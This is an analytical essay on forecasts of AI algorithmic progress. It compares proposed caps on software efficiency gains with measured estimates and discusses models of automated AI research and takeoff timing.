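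If the comparison should include the compute evolution used to prepare humans to learn, human learning would be no evidence of room for algorithmic improvement. Under Cotra's evolution hypothesis, that compute is 10⁴¹ FLOP, so a 10²⁸ FLOP training run would use 13 orders of magnitude less than producing a human.

Two replies weaken this objection. Davidson and Houlden point out that the genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, which is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, so most of what an adult knows must come from learning during life. Evolution's search also happened only once, whereas developers need compute for every training run. If researchers found an equally good starting point, they could build it into every later system with almost no extra compute.

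The replies show that learning as efficient as the brain's is possible, but not that researchers can work out how to achieve it within a few decades. A model should account for the difficulty of that search in its returns to research. A forecaster who uses only a cap, as Cotra and Epoch AI do, can account for it only by lowering the cap, and so should probably choose a lower one than Forethought's argument implies.

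### A finite number of algorithms

Eth and Davidson argue more abstractly that there must be a limit. A fixed stock of hardware can run only a finite number of algorithms, so one of them must be the best, and returns to research must eventually fall to zero, however high they are today. They add that signals take time to cross the hardware, which limits how fast improvements can take effect.

The argument is sound for performance on fixed hardware, but it does not help estimate how far away the limit is. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 640 billion different programs, whether the best of them is slightly better than today's or vastly better. Eth and Davidson call this number "incredibly large" and say that other limits may be much lower.

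A limit on performance does not guarantee a limit on effective compute, the quantity that caps apply to. Suppose that base-year algorithms never score above 90% on some test, however much compute they use, and that a later algorithm scores 95%. Performance has risen by five points, but the measured gain in effective compute is infinite because no amount of base-year compute would match the new score. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by Forethought in August 2026, gives a similar example in which an AI system becomes perfectly reliable. The average time between its failures becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers reaches 100%.

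*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also lists several limits that could stop progress before it reaches the best possible algorithm. Neural networks might be much worse than some other use of the same compute, and training data might lack information that a system needs. Forethought's estimate of 12 OOMs is for any kind of software, so a forecaster who expects developers to keep using neural networks needs the limit for neural networks instead.

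Eth and Davidson offer other reasons for thinking the limit is far above the first automated researchers. Humans were the first species intelligent enough for science, and it would be a coincidence if the first were also close to the best possible. Human abilities vary widely, and people still gain from larger populations, specialisation and new culture. These points make a limit exactly at human level unlikely, but they are weaker evidence for 12 OOMs than for 3, because 3 OOMs above a human expert would already be a great deal.

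Sceptics reply that programmers often get most of the available gains quickly. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a blog post about the risk of sudden AI takeoff, says the games programmer John Carmack soon reached the best achievable software on each new generation of hardware. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* gives the example of sorting a list, where the largest gain came between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, and later methods improved on QuickSort only slightly.

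Sorting a million items takes BubbleSort about 500 billion comparisons and QuickSort about 28 million, a gain of more than four orders of magnitude. Any sorting method based on comparisons provably needs at least about 18.5 million on average, so less than a factor of two remained after QuickSort.

The history of sorting supports the sceptics only if training improves in a similar way. Programmers got close to the limit for sorting in three years because the task was simple and the limit was not far off. Training has been improving for over a decade, and the essay's author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest part of the case. Carmack's example fits Davidson and Houlden's paper. They suspect that past researchers benefited from picking easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and they cut their estimate of returns from 3 to 1.7 partly because a fixed stock of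 chips would offer no new scales.

### Estimated limits and a proved one

The March note's estimate for chips has a firmer basis than its estimate for software. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, which allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought assumed about 10 erasures per FLOP, which gives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Chips at the time achieved about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, leaving 6.5 OOMs of possible improvement. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further. Each step can be checked, and only the number of erasures per FLOP is a rough guess. The software estimate isn't based on a comparable physical law, although the note's title applies the word "physical" to both.

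A mathematical result from November 2026 shows that further improvement is possible. Schoolbook multiplication of two square matrices (grids of numbers) with n rows takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) explains that programmers can apply such a shortcut to larger matrices by cutting them into blocks. Strassen's shortcut lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

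Researchers then spent decades bringing the exponent of matrix multiplication down to about 2.37. It cannot go below 2, because a computer must at least write down the n² entries of the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gave an outside account of it later that month.

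On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean, a program that checks proofs. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that such a proof means the old conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries is false. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the November paper covers every number system.

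Joubert notes in *The Million Dollar Matrix Multiply* that matrix multiplication is one of the biggest uses of compute in AI training, so the theorem might seem to limit training. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n³ is 10¹² operations and n^2.25 is 10⁹. If only the exponent mattered, faster multiplication could reduce the number of operations by at most 3 OOMs.

But the exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become very large. It ignores constant factors, which can cancel the advantage at practical sizes, and nobody uses the methods behind the 2.37 figure in practice. The theorem also concerns the exact product of any two matrices, whereas developers can train with smaller or fewer matrices, accept approximate products, or choose better data. None of the seven gains in Davidson and Houlden's table depends on multiplying matrices faster.

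A comparable theorem about training would need an exact definition of the task. Matrix multiplication has such a definition, but nobody has formally defined a system that can do AI research, so a lower bound can't yet be proved.

The history of the exponent is still a useful test of how forecasters choose caps. An observer in 2025 who saw progress slowing near 2.37 might have taken that figure for the limit, but OpenAI's exponent of 9/4 reduces the computation needed to multiply matrices with 10,000 rows by a factor of about three. Many experts expected the exponent to be 2, which would have reduced it by a further factor of ten. Measured against OpenAI's result, the trend was too pessimistic and expert opinion too optimistic, even though mathematicians had defined the problem exactly and studied it for 57 years.

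## Two recent models: AI Futures and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker

Forethought's estimate of about 12 OOMs depends on a comparison with the brain. Two models from late 2025 start instead from what AI agents can already do. Neither gives a numerical limit on algorithmic improvement, and in both, the inputs to research determine how quickly algorithms improve.

Both models use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

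### How software improves in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, presented its model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers. The group extends the trend in time horizons to the length it thinks such an AI would need, then works out how much effective compute is required to reach that length.

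Like other forecasters, the group multiplies training compute by the algorithmic gain, which it calls software efficiency, S. In most of its simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AGI, so a low cap on S would considerably delay the forecast dates.

Software efficiency follows the same research equation as in Davidson's model:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort.

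Research effort combines the number of experiments a company can run with research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The number of experiments depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which both have diminishing returns. Ten times as many coders get about three times as much done, and ten times as much compute has about 4.5 times the effect. Taste improves as effective compute grows, so better software makes AI a better researcher, which improves software further.

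With coding labour and compute held fixed, whether this feedback can sustain itself depends on how fast taste improves. If taste doubles m times for every doubling of effective compute, research effort grows as S^m and the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress speeds up if m is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The group's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter instead.

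### What stops the growth

The model has an upper limit, which the group calls the limits of intelligence, and AI abilities level off as they approach it. One of the developers explained in the comments on the post that the limit applies to research taste. It therefore caps an input to research, whereas the caps of Cotra and Epoch AI apply to the algorithmic gain itself. The group does not give the limit in OOMs in the post.

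A limit on taste does not stop software from improving. If taste, coding labour and compute all stayed constant, S would grow as a power of time. At the median β, doubling the years of research would multiply S by about nine. S would grow by a smaller percentage each year but never reach a maximum.

The need to run experiments also limits the pace of research. Coding labour and compute complement each other, so even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor. The group's 90% interval for that factor runs from 2 to 201. Uncertainty about this factor affects the forecast more than the ultimate limit does.

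The group reports that the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat but usually have little effect on the time from full automation to superintelligence, and it does not list them among the most important inputs. The date of the Automated Coder depends mainly on how fast the time horizon currently doubles, the horizon an Automated Coder needs, and whether each doubling is easier than the last.

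The group's earlier AI 2027 model mistakenly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find. It predicted a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, in January 2027, while the new model predicts one in December 2031. The group attributes about two years of the roughly five-year difference to diminishing returns and smaller early speed-ups from AI, one to including compute for experiments in the model, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to other inputs.

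### The dates, and a failed prediction

The forecasts have moved a good deal since then.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median or likely date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2032 (model alone: late 2030) |
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | 2030 (model alone: 2029) |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
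| November 2026 | All the update's authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The April revision comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Their forecasts assume that developers do not deliberately slow down.

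The main reason for the November revision was a METR study of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR spent eleven weeks there, with access to internal data and staff. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR found that the company's combined benchmark score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

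METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model.

Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, which moved the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher earlier, to February 2027. Extending the recent rate of progress with no further speed-up gives July or September 2027.

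With dates this close, a cap could delay the milestone only if it were only slightly above the 2026 level. It could still limit progress afterwards, when AI does the research and software improves fastest.

### A simpler version with no maximum

Thomas Kwa of METR found the model very complex, though he admired its detail and thought some of it necessary. He objected to how strongly its forecasts depend on time horizons. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he points out that one of the more complex model's 33 inputs, which sets whether doublings get easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In the discussion below the December post, he also questioned the time horizons the model requires. Lifland had set the requirement at about 130 years of human work, and Kwa thought even three years would be more than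 enough.

Kwa's replacement model has eight inputs and does not use time horizon. Software efficiency is growing fivefold a year at the start, in January 2026, and each improvement makes the next one harder. People still do whatever work AI cannot. AI's share of research work rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% without reaching it. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. Software efficiency rises by 3 to 8 orders of magnitude by 2035, and the equations set no maximum.

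The model is simple enough to add a cap to and see the effect. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could do 37.5% of research work in January 2026, and reaching 99% takes about 6.3 OOMs more effective compute. Under his projection, physical compute supplies 2.3 of those by mid-2032, leaving 4 for software. The table replaces his software equation with a hard stop. These figures follow from METR's central inputs, but METR did not publish them.

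| Cap on software gains from January 2026 | Year of 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2032 |
| 4 OOMs | 2032 |
| 3 OOMs | 2036 |
| 2 OOMs | 2040 |

Kwa's own test of diminishing returns gives a much smaller effect. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of his range, delays the date only to 2034. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress "hits a wall". Progress would hit such a wall if cumulative algorithmic improvement were capped at 3 OOMs or less.

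### Why slower compute means slower algorithms

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a much smaller model to ask what happens if compute growth slows. Their answer depends on four steps.

They assume that an agent's time horizon depends only on effective training compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the algorithmic gain A. They make no assumption yet about the shape of that relationship.

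Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute. If E is the compute that a company spends on experiments, the research equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to E^λ / A^β. When E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, because A's growth slows whenever A^β grows faster than E^λ and speeds up whenever it grows more slowly. In the long run, A therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

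They then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of a company's research compute. Training compute and experiment compute therefore grow at the same rate, g, and effective compute grows at g · (1 + λ/β).

Finally, they observe that time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, this is possible only if each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the time horizon by a constant percentage, which they estimate at about 0.45%. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to g, so it halves if g halves.

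With their value of 0.95 for λ/β, algorithmic efficiency grows almost as fast as compute. The next table compares this with a forecast that extends the algorithmic trend regardless of what happens to compute. The table assumes that compute has been growing fourfold a year.

| Annual growth in compute | Algorithms, fixed trend | Effective compute, fixed trend | Algorithms, tied to compute | Effective compute, tied to compute |
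|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.7× | 15× | 3.7× | 15× |
| 2× | 3.7× | 7.5× | 1.9× | 3.9× |
| 1.25× | 3.7× | 4.7× | 1.2× | 1.5× |

The top row agrees well with the evidence. Effective compute growing 15-fold a year implies that time horizons lengthen about 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold growth of a seven-month doubling time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also estimate algorithmic progress directly from time horizons, at about 3.5× a year, but with a wide 95% interval (about 2× to 37×).

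### The delays they find

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated future compute from OpenAI's projections of its spending up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that growth continues at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. On that path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows.

AI then reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend continues. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the one-month horizon comes seven years later than it would if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens before 2028, while compute is still growing quickly.

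They checked the assumed relationship between compute and time horizon on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explains about 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. But the line flattens slightly at the highest levels of compute. When they let the benefit of compute decline accordingly, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. They regard the test as consistent with their theory but not decisive, since it covers only two families.

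The AI Futures group argues instead that the time-horizon trend must eventually accelerate, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If Kokotajlo removes the acceleration and keeps his other inputs, his forecast for the Automated Coder moves five years later, to 2034. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker have no data on models near that level of ability, so their test cannot show whether the trend will accelerate.

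### Compute as a substitute for a cap

Tying algorithmic progress to compute can produce about the same total as a cap. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year for five years and then by 25% a year for another twenty. Over those 25 years, a fixed algorithmic trend would add 14 OOMs, while the compute-driven equation adds about 5 to 6, depending on how quickly research adjusts to the slowdown. That is close to the median cap of 5.2 OOMs from Epoch AI's staff poll.

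This approach has an advantage over a cap because the forecaster needs to predict spending and chip production, for which there are budgets and contracts, instead of the best algorithm anyone could ever find. But like Davidson's equation without a ceiling, it limits the rate of progress and not the total.

The AI Futures Model sets a looser bound because AI supplies part of the research effort. A slowdown in compute reduces the number of experiments, but research taste can still improve. The bound therefore depends on how quickly AI gains research taste and how far taste can replace experiments. Both are hard to measure, and the November revision suggests that the group was badly wrong about some of these inputs or about how the model connects them. This possible error is a stronger objection to the model than its lack of a stated maximum. The group has accepted METR's estimate and changed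 its forecast, although it could argue that the estimate is uncertain.

### The assumption that rules out runaway progress

The strongest objection to Whitfill, Snodin and Becker is that their model treats compute as the only input to research. If labour does not limit progress, then no number of AI researchers can speed it up, and runaway self-improvement in software is impossible. They acknowledge this and say that their model holds only until such a process begins.

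Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also test a version in which labour counts for about two thirds of research input and compute for one third. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the labour in this version is OpenAI's human staff, which grows 1.6-fold a year, whereas the objection is about AI labour.

Their equation can be extended to the case where AI does all the research labour and that labour grows in step with effective compute. With their parameter values, algorithms then improve at 2.6 times the growth rate of compute instead of 0.95 times. Progress is much faster but still proportional to growth in compute, so halving that growth still halves the rate of progress.

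A slowdown in compute guarantees a slowdown in algorithms as long as labour's share multiplied by λ/β is below 1. Above 1, that guarantee fails and a software-only singularity becomes possible. The paper's values give 0.64. The roughly equivalent quantity in Forethought's simulations, the returns to research, has a median of 1.2. The disagreement about whether compute can replace a cap therefore depends largely on this number.

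METR's findings at Anthropic offer some evidence. METR judged that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although the public version of its report omits the details. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that compute for experiments is a likely cause, as Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model would suggest. He also objects that the AI Futures Model treats the step from automated AI research to expert ability in every field as one more research milestone. That step may depend on collecting data outside AI, and METR's study gives no evidence about this.

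The model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker can be used to test his explanation for the acceleration. If training compute kept growing fourfold a year, compute for experiments would have to grow about 50-fold a year for total progress to run at 1.9 times its old rate in the long run. For a speed-up of 1.1, the bottom of METR's range, growth of about fivefold a year would be enough. If the central estimate of 1.9 is right, compute for experiments is probably not the whole explanation, and the assumption that labour does not matter looks doubtful.

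## Measured gains set against the caps

Cotra's caps count gains from 2020 and Epoch AI's from 2022, so by the end of 2026 four to six years of progress counted toward them. How much of each cap has been used up depends on how progress is measured. For language models, published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 9% a year to about sixtyfold a year, largely because researchers have used the term for different things.

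### Four estimates

Forecasters most often quote a gain of about threefold a year. This figure rounds up an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months. They recorded how well 231 language models predicted two standard collections of text, and fitted a scaling law in which algorithms improve at a steady rate. The estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Transformer accounted for almost two years' worth of the progress. Another 8 to 16 months' worth came from "Chinchilla scaling", DeepMind's 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used.

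In a newsletter post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the lead author, has since given the estimate a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year. The method also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any moment. Parker Whitfill argued that the true growth rate might therefore be as little as a ninth of the estimate, and Ho conceded that this objection could be devastating.

*Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post from about 2024, starts from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2020. The writer guessed how much compute each improvement of the next four years had saved: 2.5× from refinements to the Transformer, 2.5× from "mixture of experts" (a design in which only part of the model works on each token), 3× from Chinchilla scaling, 2.2× from better data, and 3.5× from techniques that OpenAI had presumably kept secret. Combining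 the guesses as probability distributions gives a median saving of 170×, or 3.6× a year. The estimate for secret techniques has the weakest evidence, mainly that rivals were struggling to match OpenAI. Without it, the total would be about 50×. The writer, who does not train models professionally, warned that published gains often shrink when developers scale them up.

We can compare actual training runs for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. OpenAI's run cost about $43,000, while Andrej Karpathy's nanochat program spends $73 to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. That is a 600-fold saving in seven years, equivalent to halving the cost every nine months.

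*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate. It combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives about 60× a year for 2023–2025, and the median gives 16×. The writer's overall judgement was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

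One critic claimed that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker algorithms, so the next model to match them looked like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reached the same score level as Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, and the fitted rate at that level was 30,000× a year. But removing both models lowered the weighted average only to 44× and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim.

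The more general objection still holds. The rates for individual score levels run from 2× to 30,000× a year, so the average depends heavily on how one weights them. The analysis also leaves out models whose compute is unknown, such as OpenAI's o1, which probably reached Grok 3's level before Grok 3 did. Even so, both sides thought 3× was too low for this kind of progress, and the critic forecast a saving of about 13× for the following year.

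### Why they disagree

MIRI's figure describes catching up with an existing model, whereas a cap in a timeline model concerns a system that nobody has trained. Progress towards the frontier looks much slower. In data from Mertens and colleagues, the compute needed for a low test score fell 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The gain common to the whole field was 7.5×, or roughly 3.5× a year. At the frontier, growth in compute could account for the entire improvement in the best score. GPT-4.5, the best late model, was less efficient relative to other OpenAI models than Llama 2 70B, the best early model, was relative to other Meta models.

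Catching up is easier partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. Nobody can distil a transformative model before one exists, so savings from distillation should not count towards a cap on algorithmic improvement for the first one. The GPT-3 estimate excludes them for this reason, while MIRI's includes them.

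Nanochat's 600× is a reduction in dollar cost, which also falls for reasons unrelated to algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a possible breakdown: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that keeps the chips busier, and 8× from better data. Only the learning algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOP. Together they give 40×, or 1.6 OOMs, over seven years, about 1.7× a year. The breakdown is a guess chosen to fit the total, but it shows how a 600-fold saving can include less than 2 OOMs of the improvement that a cap limits.

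The GPT-3 estimate can also include gains in hardware utilization, which brings it closer to a measure of improvement per dollar. OpenAI used about a fifth of its chips' theoretical peak speed when it trained GPT-3, and developers have since at least doubled that share. Including this gain raises the estimate from 170× to about 414×, but a forecaster who already measures compute in FLOP actually performed would be counting it twice.

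*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress in inference, the running of a finished model, is around 3× a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This is similar to the pretraining figure, but Byrnes attributes most of the inference gain to distillation, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

The threefold estimate also leaves out post-training, in which developers train a model further on human feedback or on problems with checkable answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gained roughly as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. They also cost more to run, so higher inference costs offset part of the saving in training. Ho's best guess for all training is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

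Better data may explain much of the measured gain. At 10× a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a million-fold gain, yet the two models' architectures are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the difference comes from developers' move from raw web pages to filtered, expert-written and machine-generated text, though he is not convinced that the numbers add up. Whether better data should count toward a cap depends on what the cap is for. Better data reduces the FLOP needed for a given ability, but data aimed at the skills that benchmarks test may do little for a system meant to do everything.

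### Byrnes's case and the replies

Byrnes's main argument relies on experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each needed to predict text equally well. Multiplying the individual savings gave 21.7×, but a model with all the innovations saved only 7.9× over an LSTM, an older architecture. Even with generous allowances for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenisers (which split text into tokens), the total was about 76×, whereas the threefold trend implies 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

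Gundlach and colleagues explained most of the gap with two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers cut the compute needed by about 77× at the scale of 2017 and by an estimated 352× at the scale of 2023. Chinchilla scaling cut it by another 3.7×, and everything else by 2.6×, for a total of 3,360×. The large-scale figures are extrapolated over about four orders of magnitude from runs of at most around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and they acknowledge that a small error in the slope for LSTMs would change these figures considerably.

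Byrnes argued that if developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed nothing except the size of their runs, the method behind the threefold figure would still have shown algorithmic progress every year, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs would have kept growing. He estimated the real improvement in learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, at perhaps 10×, or about 30% a year.

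Byrnes also argued that engineering gains cannot compound for long, since chips cannot be more than 100% busy and a number cannot take up less than one bit. Developers may also count some of these gains twice. A company that buys more chips may lose efficiency because they are harder to coordinate, then count restoring that efficiency as algorithmic progress on top of the extra compute. Byrnes suspected that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had done this when estimating progress at about 4× a year, but acknowledged that he himself had never trained a language model.

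Byrnes was more interested in an older dispute about how quickly researchers exhaust an idea than in forecasting. He thinks they soon get close to the limit of a given approach with the available data and hardware, and stay there until somebody finds a different approach. If so, a low cap is reasonable for today's methods but would not apply to their replacements.

One reader replied that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a handful of techniques, while recent DeepSeek and Kimi models use more than a dozen others. Muon alone, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters, saves about half the compute. Hans Gundlach answered that the study deliberately stopped in 2023, when the data behind the threefold figure end. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× to 10× in response. The same reader also gave figures that supported Byrnes on another point, showing that large training runs from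 2019 to 2024 used 30% to 55% of their chips' capacity, with no steady rise.

Another reader doubted that the threefold estimate confuses scale with progress, because its data include models of different sizes from the same years and the statistics could in principle separate the two. In practice, size and date rise together so closely that the statistics separate them poorly. Others objected that post-training lets a small model match a larger one and so belongs in any measure of efficiency. Byrnes agreed that post-training matters but pointed out that a study of text prediction could not have measured it.

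Ho accepted much of the criticism of his method but did not lower his estimate to Byrnes's level. He considered the extrapolation from small runs very bold, but noted that abilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent gains cannot easily explain. His reply seems right about recent years. Byrnes's argument is strongest against the long trend from 2012, which includes the switch to Transformers.

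In this dispute, the choice of starting point matters most for the caps. Gundlach and colleagues show that as runs get larger, the efficiency of a mixture-of-experts Transformer grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but does not grow relative to an ordinary Transformer. Cotra counted from 2020, when developers already used Transformers, so the growing advantage over LSTMs does not count against her caps. Chinchilla scaling and the smaller innovations do, and by 2023 they amounted to at most about 10×, or 1 OOM. The threefold-a-year trend gives 1.4 OOMs for the same three years, so the two accounts differ much less when gains are counted from 2020 than from 2012.

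### How much of each cap is gone

At a rate of threefold a year, algorithmic progress adds up to 2.9 orders of magnitude (OOMs) between the end of 2020 and the end of 2026. That exceeds the two caps that Cotra set at 2 OOMs and nearly reaches the two she set at 3 OOMs. She meant all four caps to hold until 2100. At the rates she assumed, the gain over the same period would be only 0.5 to 0.9 OOMs.

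The next table extends each annual rate over the whole period, although no study measured all of it. It includes the pooled figure from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which averages four estimates and gives half the weight to the one from inference prices. The last column compares four years of progress from 2022 with the distribution of caps that Epoch AI drew from its staff poll.

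| Estimate | Gain a year | Gain in six years | Cotra's caps used up | Share of Epoch AI's polled caps exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, learning algorithms only | 1.3× | 0.7 OOMs | none | 0% |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 2.4 OOMs | two | 4% |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 2.9 OOMs | two, and nearly two more | 6% |
| GPT-3 estimate | 3.6× | 3.3 OOMs | four | 10% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, most capable models | 6× | 4.7 OOMs | five | 22% |
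| Epoch AI newsletter, all training | 10× | 6.0 OOMs | all six | 34% |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 7.2 OOMs | all six | 45% |

Epoch AI's cap has held up much better than Cotra's. On the threefold estimate, only the lowest 6% of the polled values are already too small, and even at MIRI's median rate, fewer than half are. Part of the reason is that a distribution running from 2.2 to 12 OOMs is hard to contradict in four years. Measured progress does not yet count against Forethought's median of 11 OOMs, because Forethought starts counting only when AI can automate AI research.

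### Why Cotra's caps are not simply refuted

Cotra's caps limit how far better algorithms can reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model. The measured gains, however, are for GPT-2, GPT-3 and systems with moderate benchmark scores. A developer who wants to match GPT-3 today knows what to aim for, and others have spent years finding more efficient ways to get there. Cotra discounted the evidence from image classifiers for the same reason.

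In image recognition, efficiency improved faster at higher levels of accuracy, and studies have found that inference prices fell faster for more demanding benchmarks. Chinchilla scaling saves more compute at larger scales, and all of Cotra's compute requirements are far larger than the training runs on which anyone has measured those savings. If these patterns hold, measurements on weak systems understate the gain for a transformative one, which counts against Cotra's caps.

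Her argument for the lowest caps holds up less well than the caps themselves. She assumed that 2020 algorithms were already fairly efficient, but over the next four years researchers cut the compute needed to match GPT-3's abilities by something like 170× (more than 2 OOMs). If the 2020 algorithms were that efficient, there should have been less room for improvement, unless the savings came mainly from aiming at a known target.

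The case against the lifetime cap is partly a case against the lifetime hypothesis itself. The hypothesis's median requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP falls to about 10²⁵ after 3 OOMs of progress, and developers had passed that figure by 2025 without producing a transformative system. If gains exceeded the cap, the 2020 requirement was probably higher than this hypothesis says, and Cotra gave larger caps to higher requirements. This explanation doesn't work for the short-horizon hypothesis, because its requirement of 10³¹ FLOP falls to 10²⁸ after 3 OOMs of progress, which was still beyond the largest runs. The measurements therefore cast the most doubt on the short-horizon cap of 2 OOMs.

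### Is progress levelling off?

Progress in overall ability shows no sign of slowing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The index does not separate the effects of algorithms from those of compute, but growth in compute cannot explain every advance. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

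MIRI's method gives nearly the same median rate, about 17× a year, for models released after July 2024 as for the whole period. This is the nearest thing to a direct test for a slowdown, and it found none up to late 2025. The evidence is limited because reasoning training arrived during those months. If reasoning was a single large step, like the switch to Transformers, it could have hidden a decline in gains from other algorithmic improvements.

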